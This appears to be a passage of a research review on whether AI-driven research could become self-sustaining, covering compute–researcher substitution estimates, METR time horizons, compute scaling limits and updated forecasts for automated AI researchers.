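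Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no data on research compute, so they assumed that it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. A later Epoch AI estimate, cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, is that OpenAI used about nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training runs in 2024. Getting the ratio wrong would not matter if the true ratio stayed constant, because the method uses only changes over time. But nobody knows whether it did, and the estimate near zero depends on this assumption more than the other does.

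The estimate of 2.58 is also fragile. It fell to 0.89, just inside the range for complements, when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute another way. Using only data since 2020, it was 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67. The estimate near zero never rose above 0.13 in their checks, but it comes from the model with the weaker data. On balance the results lean slightly towards complements, and a few better measurements could reverse that.

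An experiment could settle more than historical data can. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that AI companies give their teams random amounts of staff and compute and compare the results. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### When software progress could sustain itself

The elasticity matters most for whether acceleration could be self-sustaining, with AI progress continuing to speed up while the number of chips and human researchers stays the same. Better algorithms would let the same chips run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, who would find still better algorithms. But ideas usually get harder to find, as they have for chips.

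Whitfill and Wu worked out when the feedback loop leads to an explosion. If the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers is above 1, an explosion happens if growth in AI researchers outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas. If the elasticity is below 1, fixed compute eventually caps research effort, and an explosion happens only if ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. They consider it implausible that ideas get easier to find, because a constant number of human researchers could then cause an explosion.

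Tom Cunningham of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and eight co-authors tried in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* to measure how strong the loop is now. Their calculation works as follows:

1. One more point on Epoch AI's capability scale, which combines many tests, takes about 15% more effective compute.
2. If the chips stay the same, algorithmic efficiency has to supply the whole 15%.
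3. Research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both grown about threefold a year, so 15% more efficiency takes about 15% more research effort.
4. The loop therefore sustains itself only if a one-point gain in capability raises research effort by at least 15%.

They estimate that productivity actually rose about 9% for each point of model score. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when the evidence that AI sped up engineers' work was inconclusive. In a later Anthropic survey, staff reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points compounds at about 9% a point. Reaching the threshold would have taken a roughly tenfold gain.

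Cunningham and his co-authors think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Staff were also judging their own work, which is only one part of research. If the true gain was twofold, the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers, the 9% would fall to 4.4%. The threshold also depends on the pace of algorithmic progress. If algorithms improved tenfold a year, which is Anson Ho's best guess for all training, each unit of research effort would have achieved about twice as much, and the threshold would fall to about 7%. The calculation therefore suggests that AI progress was not yet sustaining itself in 2026, but it doesn't rule this out. The 9% is also an average since early 2025, and the effect of each extra point has probably grown.

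AI can also speed up research for a while before the gains stall. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use 50 units of compute, and AI researchers can improve only one. A tenfold improvement cuts the total from 100 units to 55. A hundredfold improvement cuts it to 50.5, and no further improvement can bring it down to 50. METR found a similar plateau when it paid for AI agents to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small public language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors cost more at the start, about $2,500 for each 1% speedup, but the returns to their work fell more slowly.

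### Doing more tasks and doing them cheaply

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) treats AI research as a set of complementary tasks and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of the tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work a unit of compute does on those tasks. A self-sustaining acceleration needs both to improve fast enough.

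Efficiency alone fails because people still have to do the tasks that AI cannot. But the limit may be high, since researchers can move to those tasks. At Tadepalli's elasticity of 0.61, unlimited AI labour on half of the tasks would raise research output to about 6 times what the researchers could do alone, and unlimited AI labour on 90% of the tasks would raise it to about 370 times. Capability alone fails because, if AI learns more tasks but its efficiency stays the same, the company has to spread a fixed stock of chips over more work.

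Tadepalli measures each kind of progress by its return, the number of times it doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. A return above 1 means that each doubling of research produces more than enough progress to support the next doubling. The return for efficiency is the ratio of two logarithmic growth rates. The work that a unit of compute does on a fixed task has grown at 0.92 a year, or 2.5-fold, and research staff at 0.86, or 2.4-fold. The return is therefore 0.92/0.86, or 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

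Tadepalli measured capability with METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that a model completes in half its attempts. This horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. If research tasks vary in length as METR's test tasks do, each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining human work. After removing the part due to growing compute, Tadepalli gets a return of 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22. A model that can do long test tasks may still fail at long research projects, so this return is probably less certain than its interval suggests.

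Both returns were above 1 in 49% of 200,000 simulations with randomly varied inputs. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of a self-sustaining acceleration, because the input ranges only reflect how much published estimates differ. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the simulations, which is more informative. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than learning all the other inputs together.

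The central estimate of 1.07 is so close to 1 that a small change in method puts it below 1. Tadepalli counts only staff as research input. If research input had grown threefold a year, as Cunningham and his co-authors assume for staff and compute together, the return would be 0.84 and progress would slow down. Earlier software estimates that Tadepalli lists include 0.83 for computer chess and 1.89 for language models. Even at 1.07, progress would accelerate only gently, with a thousandfold increase in cumulative research multiplying the growth rate by about 1.6 in the model's long run.

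The model leaves out experimental and training compute, the two bottlenecks that worry sceptics most. It covers when AI labour can replace human labour in research, but not whether a company would have enough chips to test the results.

### Dividing up the work

Even with plenty of chips, a company might not be able to use all its AI researchers at once. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) imagines trying to double a robot factory's productivity. No number of engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test each round of improvements before starting the next.

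Most growth models assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion however many there already are. Trammell, Epoch AI's head of economics, instead assumes a limit on how much research can usefully happen in parallel. Effective research is then the smaller of the research effort available and the amount that can run in parallel, so the elasticity of substitution between the two is zero.

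Adding chips or researchers speeds up AI research only so far, for two reasons. First, each step in a training run has to wait for earlier steps, so more chips allow more runs but do not make each one finish sooner. If a line of research needs five rounds of experiments, each based on the last, and a round takes 30 days, the work takes 150 days whether ten researchers or a million plan it. Second, researchers have to learn from each other's results and avoid repeating each other's work.

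Better tools can raise the limit, and the outcome depends on how fast they do so:

- If the limit rises at least as fast as research effort, the usual models are right.
- If it rises more slowly than research effort but faster than the technology itself, an explosion still happens but takes longer.
- If it rises only fast enough to support steady growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without starting an acceleration.

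Trammell expects automated researchers to be easier to coordinate than people. New copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and results without years of training, which could cause a sharp, one-time rise in how many researchers can usefully work on a problem at once. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so a large team of them may explore fewer ideas than a smaller human team. Nobody has measured how fast the limit on useful team size rises. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed time and recording when extra agents stop helping.

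### Smaller experiments and different researchers

Researchers can respond to scarce compute by running smaller experiments. A company with enough chips for 10 full-size experiments could run 10,000 at a thousandth of the size. If the small runs reliably predicted what would work in large ones, compute would be much less of a bottleneck.

Companies already learn from small experiments, so the past data include the benefits. Whitfill and Wu's calculation allows for such experiments, and a fixed gain from them, even a thousandfold one, would not change the estimated elasticity or the conditions for an intelligence explosion. To change either, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small runs.

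There are reasons to doubt that small experiments could replace large ones indefinitely. Anson Ho reports for Epoch AI that Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Good ideas can also fail in small experiments. Ho adds that reasoning training would probably have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2.

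Better judgement about which experiments to run would save compute too. In an Anthropic comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, while the company's 2025 models did so 50% of the time. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), two participants said that AI can easily produce many ideas and that the hard part is telling the good ones from the bad. Compute remains the bottleneck if that takes an experiment for each idea, but it would be much less of one if models learn to do it by reasoning.

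Companies might also look for different algorithms. Much past progress came from methods that work best in large training runs, perhaps because growing compute gave researchers little reason to look for others. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that researchers with fixed compute might instead find methods that make better use of small runs, as academic labs do now. Ho doubts that such methods are easy to find, since nobody has found many yet. He thinks better training data is a more promising way around the limit, though participants in five of the interviews named data as a bottleneck too.

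A deeper objection is that all the estimates of substitution come from human researchers. Human teams cannot grow a thousandfold in a year or read every result their company has produced, and AI researchers might do both. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls it a strong assumption that hundreds of thousands or millions of artificial researchers would have a negligible effect. These differences are a good reason to distrust the estimates, but not to assume that the true elasticity is higher. It could also be lower, because past changes in compute per researcher were far smaller than a thousandfold increase in researchers would cause, and inputs that replace each other easily in small amounts may not do so in large ones.

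A bottleneck can also leave room for a large one-time gain. Cunningham and his co-authors cite an estimate that staff pay accounts for roughly a third of the cost of developing a frontier model. If the same share applies to research, Jones and Tonetti's formula implies that unlimited thinking with fixed compute would raise research effort 1.5-fold at an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, 3.4-fold at 0.75 and 38-fold at 0.9. Thinking and compute are complements at all three values, so compute would eventually set the pace. But at 0.9, a year of research could still accomplish what would take decades at the old pace.

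## What slower physical growth would do to AI forecasts

Developers have increased the compute they use to train frontier models four- to fivefold a year, while the chip factories and power stations that supply it expand by a few percent to a few tens of percent a year. Training compute has grown faster because developers have spent more and taken a larger share of the world's chips. Neither trend can continue indefinitely, and forecasters disagree about what will happen to AI capabilities when spending and share stop growing.

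### Where the growth in training compute comes from

The compute in a training run is the money spent on it multiplied by the computation each dollar buys. If computation per dollar rises 1.4-fold a year, fivefold annual growth in compute requires spending on the largest run to rise about 3.6-fold a year (5/1.4). On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for 79% of the growth and better chips for 21%.

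Some of the extra money pays for longer training runs. Epoch AI estimates that training time for frontier language models has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020, which leaves a factor of about 2.6 a year for growth in the hardware in use at any moment. It expects developers to gain little from runs longer than about nine months, a length they would reach around 2027 on current trends.

If price-performance keeps rising 1.4-fold a year but spending growth falls to 20% a year, compute grows about 1.7-fold a year (1.4 × 1.2).

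| Measure | Spending grows 3.6 times a year | Spending grows 1.2 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in training compute | 5 times (+400%) | 1.7 times (+68%) |
| Compute of the largest run after five years | 3,125 times | 13 times |
| Cost after five years of a run that costs $1 billion now | about $580 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Time for compute to grow tenfold | 17 months | 53 months |

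The scenario in the first column cannot last long. A single $580 billion run would cost more than half of what the industry is investing in chips and data centres in 2026, which Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts at almost $1 trillion a year. The scenario in the second column is severe, because the largest cloud companies are still raising their investment by about 70% a year. If that continued and chips improved 1.4-fold a year, compute would grow about 2.4-fold a year.

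OpenAI and Anthropic have grown faster than the industry because they started with a small share of its chips. They used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. In an example from Epoch AI, two companies with a 20% share quadruple their compute every year while the world's compute triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% after five. After that, they can grow only as fast as the world's supply. For that supply to quadruple every year, the industry would have to more than double its investment each year. Investment is now almost 1% of world output, so three doublings would take it to about 8%.

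### Measuring capability by the length of a task

A forecast of AI capabilities also needs a measure that has risen steadily for years. Most forecasts of this kind use the time horizon, which METR calculates in four steps, as it explains in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*:

1. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed.
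2. It has an AI agent attempt each task six times.
3. It fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time people needed.
4. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the agent's time horizon. METR also reports the length at which it crosses 80%.

The time horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the AI works, since agents usually finish several times faster than people. The people METR pays to do the tasks know little about the project beforehand, so a two-hour task is one a new hire could do in two hours.

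Between 2019 and 2025 the time horizon doubled about every seven months, growing about 3.3-fold a year. Growth has been faster recently, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. METR later warned that its tasks were too short to measure horizons above 16 hours reliably. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which had a horizon of about 12 hours.

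In November 2026 METR added much longer tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task they can finish is doubling every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year.

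The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a consistent error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Equal proportional increases in time horizon are also not equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Part of the early trend reflects this easier range, so a forecast fitted to those years is less reliable.

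The tasks also have answers that a program can check. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### If capability follows compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, work out what a slowdown would do to the time horizon. They start with two equations:

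$$Y = F(AC) \qquad\qquad \frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta} E^{\lambda}$$

Here $Y$ is the time horizon, $A$ algorithmic efficiency, $C$ training compute and $E$ the compute used for experiments. The exponent $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and $\lambda$ measures how much extra experiments help. In the long run, the second equation implies that $A$ grows at $\lambda/\beta$ times the growth rate of $E$. If training and experiments get steady shares of a company's compute, $C$ and $E$ both grow at the same rate as the total, so halving that rate halves the long-run growth rate of the time horizon.

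This requires $F$ to be a power law, so that each tenfold rise in compute multiplies the horizon by the same amount. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but not in method. A tenfold rise in compute multiplied the horizon by about 2.8. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the families, or 95% after correcting for models trained on too little data for their size. The gains levelled off slightly for the largest models.

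The forecast bases future compute on OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. A one-month horizon at 50% reliability then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown. If the levelling-off at the top is real, a one-week horizon is delayed by seven years instead of two.

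The newest measurements are already ahead of these dates. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes in August 2025. At the old pace, a 40-hour horizon would have followed around the start of 2028, but METR reported one by November 2026. Faster growth in compute cannot explain the difference, because OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. If the past relationship between compute and horizon had held, that growth would have doubled the horizon about every six months, but it doubled in less than four.

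Reinforcement learning may have given developers a one-time boost. The LessWrong post *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* argues that they scaled it up quickly from a small base, and that the boost will end once reinforcement learning uses about as much compute as pre-training. *METR time horizons*, a post from early 2026, predicted that growth in time horizons would slow for this reason in 2026 or 2027. Growth had not slowed by November 2026.

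If the current pace holds, the horizon would reach one month, about 167 working hours, after two more doublings, around mid-2027. Slower spending from 2028 would come too late to delay that. The equations could still be right about later milestones, but the forecast depends on the past ratio between compute and horizon, which has already changed.

### Longer waits for larger projects

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) explains why spending might slow even if investors stay optimistic. No investor wants to risk a thousandfold increase at once, so companies increase spending in steps, each taking longer than the last, and check the returns before starting the next.

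| Investment in compute | Main constraint | Estimated lead time |
|---|---|---|
| under $30 million | renting chips | about 0 years |
| $30 million to $1 billion | buying chips | about 6 months |
| $3 billion | building a data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | a very large data centre or power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| $300 billion | a new leading-edge chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

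By this estimate, each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to lead times. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and that amount was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would reach $1 trillion around 2030, but longer lead times move the date to about 2035.

So far, spending has sped up instead. In 2026 OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute, three times as much as in 2025. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts yearly growth at fourfold for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. One reason spending sped up is that investors saw returns without waiting for each new data centre. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, from models running on chips it already had.

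The estimated lead times still look right or, in some cases, too short. A gas plant ordered today, for example, will probably take longer than the estimated two to three years, because the wait for gas turbines is five years. Epoch AI also expects that no data centre much larger than xAI's Colossus 2 will open until the second half of 2027, followed by a return to the trend. The physical delays are real, but companies have so far used money to get around them, partly by renting chips that other companies had ordered years earlier. As the leading companies' share of the world's compute rises, fewer such chips will be left to rent.

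### Forecasts that include automated research

The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025, also expects compute to grow more slowly. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that AI had progressed at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure later revised to 75%. They expected slower growth in compute and research staff to reduce the pace of progress further, before counting any help from AI.

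*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) uses a model that estimates the effective compute needed for an "automated coder", an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. The model then projects when companies will reach that level. The forecasters first set the level using METR's time horizon, but now prefer estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

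The group's forecast moved much further in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

Their main evidence is a study of Anthropic by METR, which spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese report on the study, Anthropic's models have gained about 29 points a year on an index of many tests since October 2025, up from 15. The new pace is 1.9 times the old one, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and other ways of judging the difficulty of the tests give 1.1 to 2.9. METR concluded that changes in the growth of training compute did not explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI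 accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up. If so, AI would supply 0.72 of the extra 0.9, which means AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast.

Even the most aggressive version of the group's model gave less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. When Lifland and colleagues kept only the model runs that matched that speed-up, the median date for the superhuman researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

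These forecasts depend heavily on one company's results. According to Globaia, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. The 80% is a guess, and the index consists mostly of tests with checkable answers. The group has also revised its views in both directions within a year. If the 2027 dates are right, AI would take over the research before a physical slowdown late in the decade. If they are a few years too early, slower growth in compute would delay the milestone further.

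### The limits to scaling through 2030

In 2024 Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* examined whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until the end of the decade. That rate exceeds the peak growth rates of mobile phones (2 times a year), solar installations (1.5 times) and human genome sequencing (3.3 times). The study identified power, chip manufacturing, data and latency as possible limits, and concluded that training runs of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030.

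The largest training runs passed 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 2025, so they would have to grow by up to 4.6 times a year (360%) to reach about 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP in 2030. An H100 does about 10<sup>15</sup> calculations a second at its peak. If chips run at 30% of their peak speed for nine months, a run of that size would need the equivalent of about 28 million H100s.

The supply of chips looks sufficient for the run. The world had the equivalent of about 20 million H100s at the end of 2025. If that stock multiplies by 2.1 to 2.5 each year, it will reach roughly 390 million to 780 million by the end of 2029, and the run would need 4% to 7% of it. One company would still have to obtain and pay for that share.

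Power is a tighter constraint. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts supported the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, or about 1.1 kilowatts each. If chips become 1.3 to 1.4 times as energy-efficient each year, four more years would cut this to between 0.3 and 0.4 kilowatts, so the run would need 8 to 11 gigawatts. The IEA expects average demand from all the world's data centres to grow by about 11 gigawatts a year. The run is feasible only if that forecast is too low or if one developer gets a very large part of the new supply, probably at several sites.

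Human text alone would not provide enough data to train a model with 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP. Under the Chinchilla rule, that model would need about 800 trillion tokens, and the usable stock of human text is about 300 trillion. Synthetic text could fill the gap if it is diverse enough. Developers could also spend much of the compute on reinforcement learning, which depends more on good tasks than on text.

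Latency, the time signals take to travel through a model and between chips, has had less attention than the other limits. It matters because the updates in a training run have to happen one after another. Learning from long tasks could make the problem worse. If an agent takes eight hours to finish a task and the model needs 1,000 rounds of learning in sequence, training takes 11 months, however many chips the developer has. Developers can avoid some of this delay by learning from unfinished attempts or using fewer, larger rounds.

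Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?*, a 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, again found scaling likely to continue through 2030. The technical case has held up reasonably well, though power is now its weakest part. The argument about lead times concerns a separate question, which is whether anyone will pay for a training run at that scale.

### The case against a slowdown

AI models improved in 2025 although training compute barely grew. This shows that capabilities can rise without larger training runs, but not that they can rise without more compute, because OpenAI's total computing power grew about fourfold that year and much of it went to experiments. Slower growth in compute could therefore still slow progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* adds that the recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the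 answers.

AI could also speed up the physical inputs. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) describe three stages in which AI first directs human workers, then robots run factories that build more robots and factories, and finally nanotechnology takes over production. In the end, they argue, the amount of physical labour could double in a matter of days. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Davidson and Will MacAskill, also discusses natural resources as a limit.

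The first stage could shorten some lead times soon. A data centre built from modules takes 24 to 30 months in the United States, including 12 to 13 months for permits. If AI removed the whole permit delay, the site would open about a year earlier. With world capacity growing 2.5-fold a year, this would give a one-time increase of up to 2.5 times in the compute available at any given date, after which yearly growth would return to the rate the factories allow. A new chip process takes five to seven years to reach volume production. If AI halved that time for a process begun in January 2027, volume production would start between mid-2029 and mid-2030.

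Robot factories would change the growth rate, but their effect depends on how quickly they multiply at first. If 10,000 construction robots were at work at the start of 2028 and their number doubled every year, there would be 320,000 by the start of 2033. With monthly doubling, there would be about 40 million by the start of 2029. Early growth is likely to be closer to yearly doubling, because the first factories need the same buildings, machine tools, chips and power connections as any other plant. Davidson and Hadshar expect the industrial explosion to start after an explosion in AI research and to proceed more slowly. An industrial explosion could end a slowdown in the 2030s, but it is unlikely to prevent one before then.

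### How substitution changes the forecast

The effect of slower compute growth on AI progress depends on how well human or AI researchers can substitute for experiments. Suppose that before the slowdown, algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year and the time horizon doubles every four months, and that the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of effective compute. Growth in compute for both training and experiments then falls from 5 times to 1.7 times a year.

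| Elasticity between researchers and experiments | Algorithmic efficiency, yearly factor | Effective compute, yearly factor | Time horizon doubles every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the slowdown | 3.0 (+200%) | 15 (+1,400%) | 4 months |
| Well above 1: researchers replace experiments | 3.0 (+200%) | 5.0 (+400%) | 7 months |
| 1 | 1.9 (+90%) | 3.2 (+220%) | 9 months |
| Near 0: experiments set the pace | 1.4 (+40%) | 2.4 (+140%) | 12 months |

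In the row for an elasticity of 1, research labour has a weight of 0.67 and staff grow 1.6-fold a year, the figures Whitfill and colleagues use for OpenAI. With any elasticity between 0 and 1, the result moves towards the bottom row over time. If the largest gains from algorithms appear only in larger training runs, progress would be slower than the upper rows suggest.

Progress slows in every row because training compute is part of effective compute. Automated research could reverse the slowdown. Suppose AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast before the slowdown, with the whole speedup coming from better algorithms. If researchers can replace experiments, progress after the slowdown is still about 30% faster than the old pace, and it could accelerate further if the feedback loop sustains itself. If experiments limit progress, it falls to about 55% of the old pace, even with AI's help.

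The rows will be easier to tell apart once the leading companies' total compute, not only their largest training run, starts to grow more slowly. On OpenAI's projections, that would happen around 2028. If the time horizon kept doubling every four months for a year or two afterwards, that would be strong evidence against the bottom row.
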